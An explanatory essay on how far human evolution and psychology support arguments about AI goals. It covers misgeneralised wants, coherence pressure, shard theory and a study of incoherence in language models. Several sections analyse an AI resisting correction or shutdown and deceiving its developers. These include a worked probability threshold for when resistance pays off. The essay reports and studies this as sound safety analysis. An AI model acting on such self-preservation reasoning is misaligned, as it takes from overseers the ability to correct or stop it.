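Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement that natural selection "trained" people only to reproduce. But prehistoric people who pursued a hot meal, a sharper axe or a popular friend, they write in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, left more descendants than people who lazed around looking at the water. Selection therefore favored people who wanted particular things and kept working towards them. The same abilities later proved useful for tasks that selection had never rewarded. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares points out that humans landed on the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

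This step depends on the claim that humans can plan in almost any domain, including new ones. The experiments with unfamiliar mazes and board games support the claim on a small scale. The moon landing is weaker evidence about individuals, since it took a huge organization and centuries of written mathematics. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require every individual to be persistent. They accept that some people give up at the first difficulty and credit humanity's largest achievements to "tenacious individuals and institutions".

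Companies want AI agents that can solve harder problems. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might require only a few simple drug discoveries, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a cure for aging would take a system persistent enough to build a very deep understanding of biochemistry. Training that rewards success at such tasks would also reward persistence. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares says that by "wanting" he means only that a system keeps steering back towards something whatever obstacles appear. Humans are just an illustration here, and the claim about machines could be true even if people were very bad at long projects.

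The third step is that an agent may not want what its trainers rewarded. If someone trains a machine to paint a barn red, it may end up preferring smooth arm movements, bright colors or approving looks, any of which would lead it to paint the barn. The main support for this step is the human example. Soares writes that aliens watching early hominids might have concluded that the hominids were trying to maximize their genetic fitness, but their descendants invented birth control. Elsewhere in the book's online supplement, he and Yudkowsky add that sperm banks gave men the chance to have hundreds of offspring, and most men showed no interest.

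Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an online poll that asked more than 1,500 people whether they would pay a dollar to have a million children around the world born with one of their chromosomes each. About 51 percent said yes, and the share fell to 30 percent at a price of $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares divide a million by the 46 chromosomes a person has and equate the offer to having 21,739 children. But a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the offer was equivalent to about twice that many. They warn against taking the poll seriously, because the respondents were mostly Yudkowsky's followers and the offer came from "a shady superbeing". The birth records are much better evidence for the same claim.

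Evolution and training also differ in ways that weaken the comparison. In an essay responding to the book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that selection could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently. Language models learn what "honest" and "helpful" mean from human writing before their developers train them to behave that way. They could understand these concepts without caring about them, but training can at least target concepts they already have. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a gloomier conclusion in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. Love and friendship evolved because people lived in groups and had to cooperate and find mates, and machines don't train under those conditions.

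Quintin Pope objects to another inference from humans, that machines will suddenly gain abilities far faster than training can supply them, as humans did once they had culture. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Selection passes on genes, so most of what a hominid learned was lost when it died unless others had copied it. Training has no such bottleneck because it changes the network that does the learning. His objection is about the speed of progress and doesn't address whether training produces planners.

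### Resistance to correction

Suppose someone offers you a pill that would make you want to murder people, and enjoy it. You would refuse because you don't want people to be murdered, even if you would enjoy it. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* uses this example to argue that any agent with goals has a reason to keep them. If its developers replace its goal, it will stop working towards the old one, which then probably won't be achieved. The same reasoning applies to being switched off, since a robot can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off.

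This incentive can be strong. Suppose an agent expects to reach its current goal with probability 0.9 if left alone and 0.1 if its developers give it a different goal. If it tries to stop them and fails, it has no chance of reaching it. Resisting is then worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1/9 chance of working, because 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1.

An agent that accepts correction is called corrigible. Yudkowsky and Soares call corrigibility "anti-natural", because the thinking an agent uses to get around a technical obstacle can also get it around a programmer's safeguard. In *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a commenter complains that supporters of this view treat models that resist correction as confirmation, but dismiss models that are easy to correct as too stupid to count. This is a fair complaint about how some people use the evidence, but it doesn't refute the reasoning about incentives.

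The murder pill argument works because readers know how they would respond. The case of the Philippine savers also supports it. They locked up their money to protect their present aims from their later ones, so an agent doesn't have to be coherent over time to protect what it wants now.

But people also let their goals change. Many couples have a child knowing that it will change what they care about. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe people who came to care about slavery after years of indifference, or whose values changed permanently after they watched a film. They also mention someone who drives to the same grocery store a hundred times and comes to value the drive, at first only a means, for its own sake.

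A reader of Soares's essay on wanting compares many human desires to a pie business, which opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, with no effort to keep it going. Another reader replies that the owner probably wants money, status and a way to support a family, and that these wants last. Both descriptions seem right, which limits what we can conclude from the murder pill, a thought experiment in which someone refuses a pill that would make them want to kill. People defend some of their values fiercely and hardly notice others changing, so we can't infer from humans which of its goals a machine would defend.

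### General ability without one fixed goal

Other writers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from humans. DragonGod (2023), in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, defines strong coherence as choosing the available action that maximizes the expected value of a single fixed utility function. Humans are the most generally capable creatures known, and their behavior doesn't fit this description well. DragonGod therefore suspects that machines with general intelligence won't fit it either, and that much safety research concerns a kind of agent nobody will build. DragonGod describes the essay as low-confidence speculation.

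DragonGod prefers shard theory, which Pope developed with Alex Turner. A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions. Certain situations activate it, and rewards strengthen or weaken it. Someone may have one shard concerned with dogs and another with diamonds, and each has little influence unless the person sees or thinks about its object. Unlike a habit in the strict sense, a shard can direct planning, as when a person whose dog is ill spends all evening comparing vets. In this account, the person needs something like a utility function only to stop the shards from wasting resources that both could use.

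This fits the traveler who wants the late film in the evening but not in the afternoon. It also explains how someone can plan well for one purpose and badly for another. But the theory risks fitting any behavior, because a researcher can always suppose that some other shard was active. Steven Byrnes, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, finds it unsatisfying because he wants to know what exactly in the brain keeps people from always pursuing their ends ruthlessly. His answer is "Approval Reward", a part of the brain's reward system that he thinks plays a large role in social life, morality and self-image. If he is right, human restraint depends on a particular mechanism that an equally capable machine could lack.

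In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagines sealing some AIs in a box and opening it much later to find the kind of progress human civilization made over centuries. He argues that ruthless agents would need to be in the box at the start or would emerge along the way. But human civilization made this progress even though, by his own account, most people aren't ruthless. The example is better evidence that open-ended progress requires planning than that it requires ruthlessness.

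Critics of DragonGod's essay reply that incoherent agents can build coherent ones. One argues that humans are just the first species capable enough to create industry and computers, and expects them to use these to build agents much more coherent than themselves. DragonGod answers that people know how to produce sophisticated intelligence only through search processes such as training, and that these don't yield utility maximizers. The critics need only one workable design. One of them suggests putting a mind inside a loop that scores its plans against a fixed goal. Evidence about humans can't settle this dispute, since it is about what engineers will be able to build.

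DragonGod also asks whether readers would take a pill that turned them into maximizers of one simple utility function. Most would presumably refuse, for the same reason they would refuse the murder pill. If agents protect the values they have, an agent with a jumble of values has a reason to resist becoming a simple maximizer.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that such an agent would still tend to become more coherent. She was answering Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that lies twitching on the ground may want exactly that series of twitches. The claim that capable agents will maximize utility therefore seems to rule out no behavior, which is the same problem as in the example of the two desserts.

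Grace replies that conflicts inside the agent matter even when an observer can explain them away. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a conversation, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second car is more likely to move once the couple settles the argument.

Her other example is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for something no better than what it had for $5. If the assistant cares about its owner's money, it has a reason to change how it weighs these things.

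Grace describes three ways this pressure could work. An agent might correct itself, its makers might correct it or select better versions, or coherent agents might outcompete wasteful ones. She expects the corrected agent to resemble the original with fewer conflicts. An agent willing to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on twelve. It would then pursue its goals more forcefully, because it would no longer undo its own work.

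She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have felt it for hundreds of thousands of years and still make the Allais choices. People shown their contradictions correct some and stand by others, which suggests the pressure is real but fairly weak. Machines may respond more strongly because developers can retrain a model in weeks, which they can't do with a human brain.

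Carlsmith doubts that most agents would gain much from becoming more coherent. Someone who wants to succeed would usually gain more from exercise or a public speaking class than from removing every inconsistency. He adds that having circular preferences at one moment is different from wanting different things at different times. The mathematical arguments for coherence don't involve time, so it isn't clear that they rule out a utility function that changes from one moment to the next.

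### How human-like a safe machine must be

Carlsmith thinks machines may well have strange motives, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much this matters. If a machine is going to reshape the world to fit its long-term goals, even a slight error in those goals could be disastrous. But he wants machines that follow instructions safely, and that depends more on what they refuse to do than on their long-term goals.

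Carlsmith compares this to a person who refuses to lie now even if it means telling five lies later, because the rule against lying applies to what they do now. A machine could likewise refuse to deceive its developers without trying to minimize deception in the world. Its idea of honesty might also differ slightly from ours. He imagines a machine that follows "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs in some odd cases. This machine is dangerous only if honesty and schmonesty require different actions in a situation where it could do serious harm.

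In the earlier calculation, suppose the agent also counts deceiving its developers as a cost *k*, and its attempt to resist works with probability *q*. It will resist only if

0.9*q* − *k* > 0.1

If success is certain, the weight *k* has to be at least 0.8 to prevent the attempt, but if the chance of success *q* is only 0.3, a *k* of 0.17 is enough. This is why Carlsmith wants developers to limit what machines can get away with as well as shape their motives. He concedes that the weight is hard to get right. If it is too low, the machine will override it, and if it is too high, the machine may become too cautious to be useful. A clever machine might also find a harmful plan that involves no deception.

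Human behavior supports Carlsmith's case in one respect. People don't share all of each other's values, and they resist being killed or brainwashed, but they aren't trying to wipe each other out, so resistance to correction doesn't by itself lead to catastrophe. But no person has had as much power as the hypothetical machine in the book, so human restraint may partly reflect a lack of opportunity. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, agrees that relying on such motives in machines smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

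### Ranking animals, people and machines

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tried to test whether intelligence and coherence go together. Humans seemed to him "hot messes", and he suspected that smarter creatures are generally less coherent. He recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning, all of whom had a PhD or were working on one. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, for a total of 60. Five then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both made a list and ranked.)

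Sohl-Dickstein asked judges to consider how well a single fixed utility function could explain each one's behavior, how well the behavior fit a consistent set of goals, and how free it was of "self-undermining". He shuffled the lists, didn't tell the judges his hypothesis, and had each judge rank only one of the two qualities.

Among living creatures, organizations and machines alike, those ranked more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. The judges also considered the models much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

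The survey measured opinions, and the judges disagreed widely about coherence, probably because they interpreted the long question differently. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that clever creatures may look incoherent because their aims are harder to guess. A crow might be as consistent as a sea anemone, but people understand less of what the crow is doing. An animal with a few fixed reflexes may also fit one utility function very well without searching for anything, as the checklist buyer did. So the survey can't show that better planners are worse at pursuing goals.

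A less coherent agent is not necessarily less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests measuring effectiveness by multiplying an agent's total capability by the fraction it uses coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 and a fraction of 0.6 would score 60. An agent with a capability of 300 and a fraction of 0.4 would score 120, twice as much despite being less coherent.

### Language models that fail in different ways

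Sohl-Dickstein later helped replace opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same problems at least 30 times each and asked whether they failed in the same way every time. The researchers divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error. The following example applies this measure to a programming problem with one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

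| Share of attempts that pass | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same problem, although about as many succeeded, so the fact that harder problems take longer doesn't fully explain the pattern.

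Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions they were equally or less coherent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger of these networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

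Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected. But Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

"Incoherence" here means something narrower than a lack of stable preferences. In the one-test example, it equals the pass rate, so a model that starts solving a problem it used to always fail becomes more incoherent by this measure. A model may also aim for the right answer every time but make different mistakes along the way, as a careful person does in long division. The finding about longer attempts is more informative because it doesn't depend on a difference in success rates.

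The study also can't rule out the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. Its main measurements required problems with a known correct answer, and the researchers believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that on tasks where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting error could come to dominate as models improve, so someone worried about a machine with a bad goal would want to test it on those tasks.

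### What each inference requires of humans

The arguments need quite different things to be true of people.

| Inference about machines | What has to be true of humans |
|---|---|
| Selection for a narrow result can produce general planners | They can plan well in unfamiliar situations when it matters |
| An agent may not want what its training rewarded | They want things other than descendants |
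| Completing long projects requires persistence | Some people and institutions persist for years |
| Agents will resist changes to their goals | They defend what they care about when they notice a threat |
| Capable agents will serve one fixed goal in every situation | They are coherent throughout |
| General ability doesn't require one fixed goal | They are capable without being coherent throughout |

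Only the inference that artificial agents will pursue one fixed goal in every situation requires humans to be coherent throughout, and humans are poor evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't use humans as evidence for this inference. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they call humans "a complicated mess of contradictory urges". They argue that machines are dangerous based on incentives and the idea that at least one of an agent's many wants will have no limit.

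An agent can also do harm without a fixed goal, as long as it holds one goal for the time the harmful plan takes. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, an online discussion, one writer distinguishes an agent that works towards a single goal in all contexts from one that can work towards different goals in different contexts. The writer thinks high capability implies only the second. The reply is that the second kind is unstable and will probably turn into the first. Humans have been the second kind throughout recorded history, which counts against a quick change in creatures like us, but this is weak evidence about machines that companies are training for longer and longer tasks.

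Long projects make it harder to compare humans with artificial agents. A medical student keeps to her plan partly because of exams, debts and teachers. An artificial agent can get similar support from a simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step towards a goal. One of Soares's readers notes that the model alone may have no lasting aim, even though the combined system behaves as if it did. Testing the model by itself would then reveal little about the system.

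DragonGod's conclusion that general ability doesn't require one fixed goal is well supported, because humans are an example and one example is enough to show that it's possible. The prediction that advanced machines won't have such a goal needs much more evidence. People contradict themselves partly because they forget, get tired and have bodies with competing needs. A machine may have none of these problems, or may have others that make it less consistent than any person.

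Resistance to correction requires the least coherence of all. A smoker who swears off cigarettes at noon and buys a pack at three can still refuse, at both times, a pill that would make him want to murder people.
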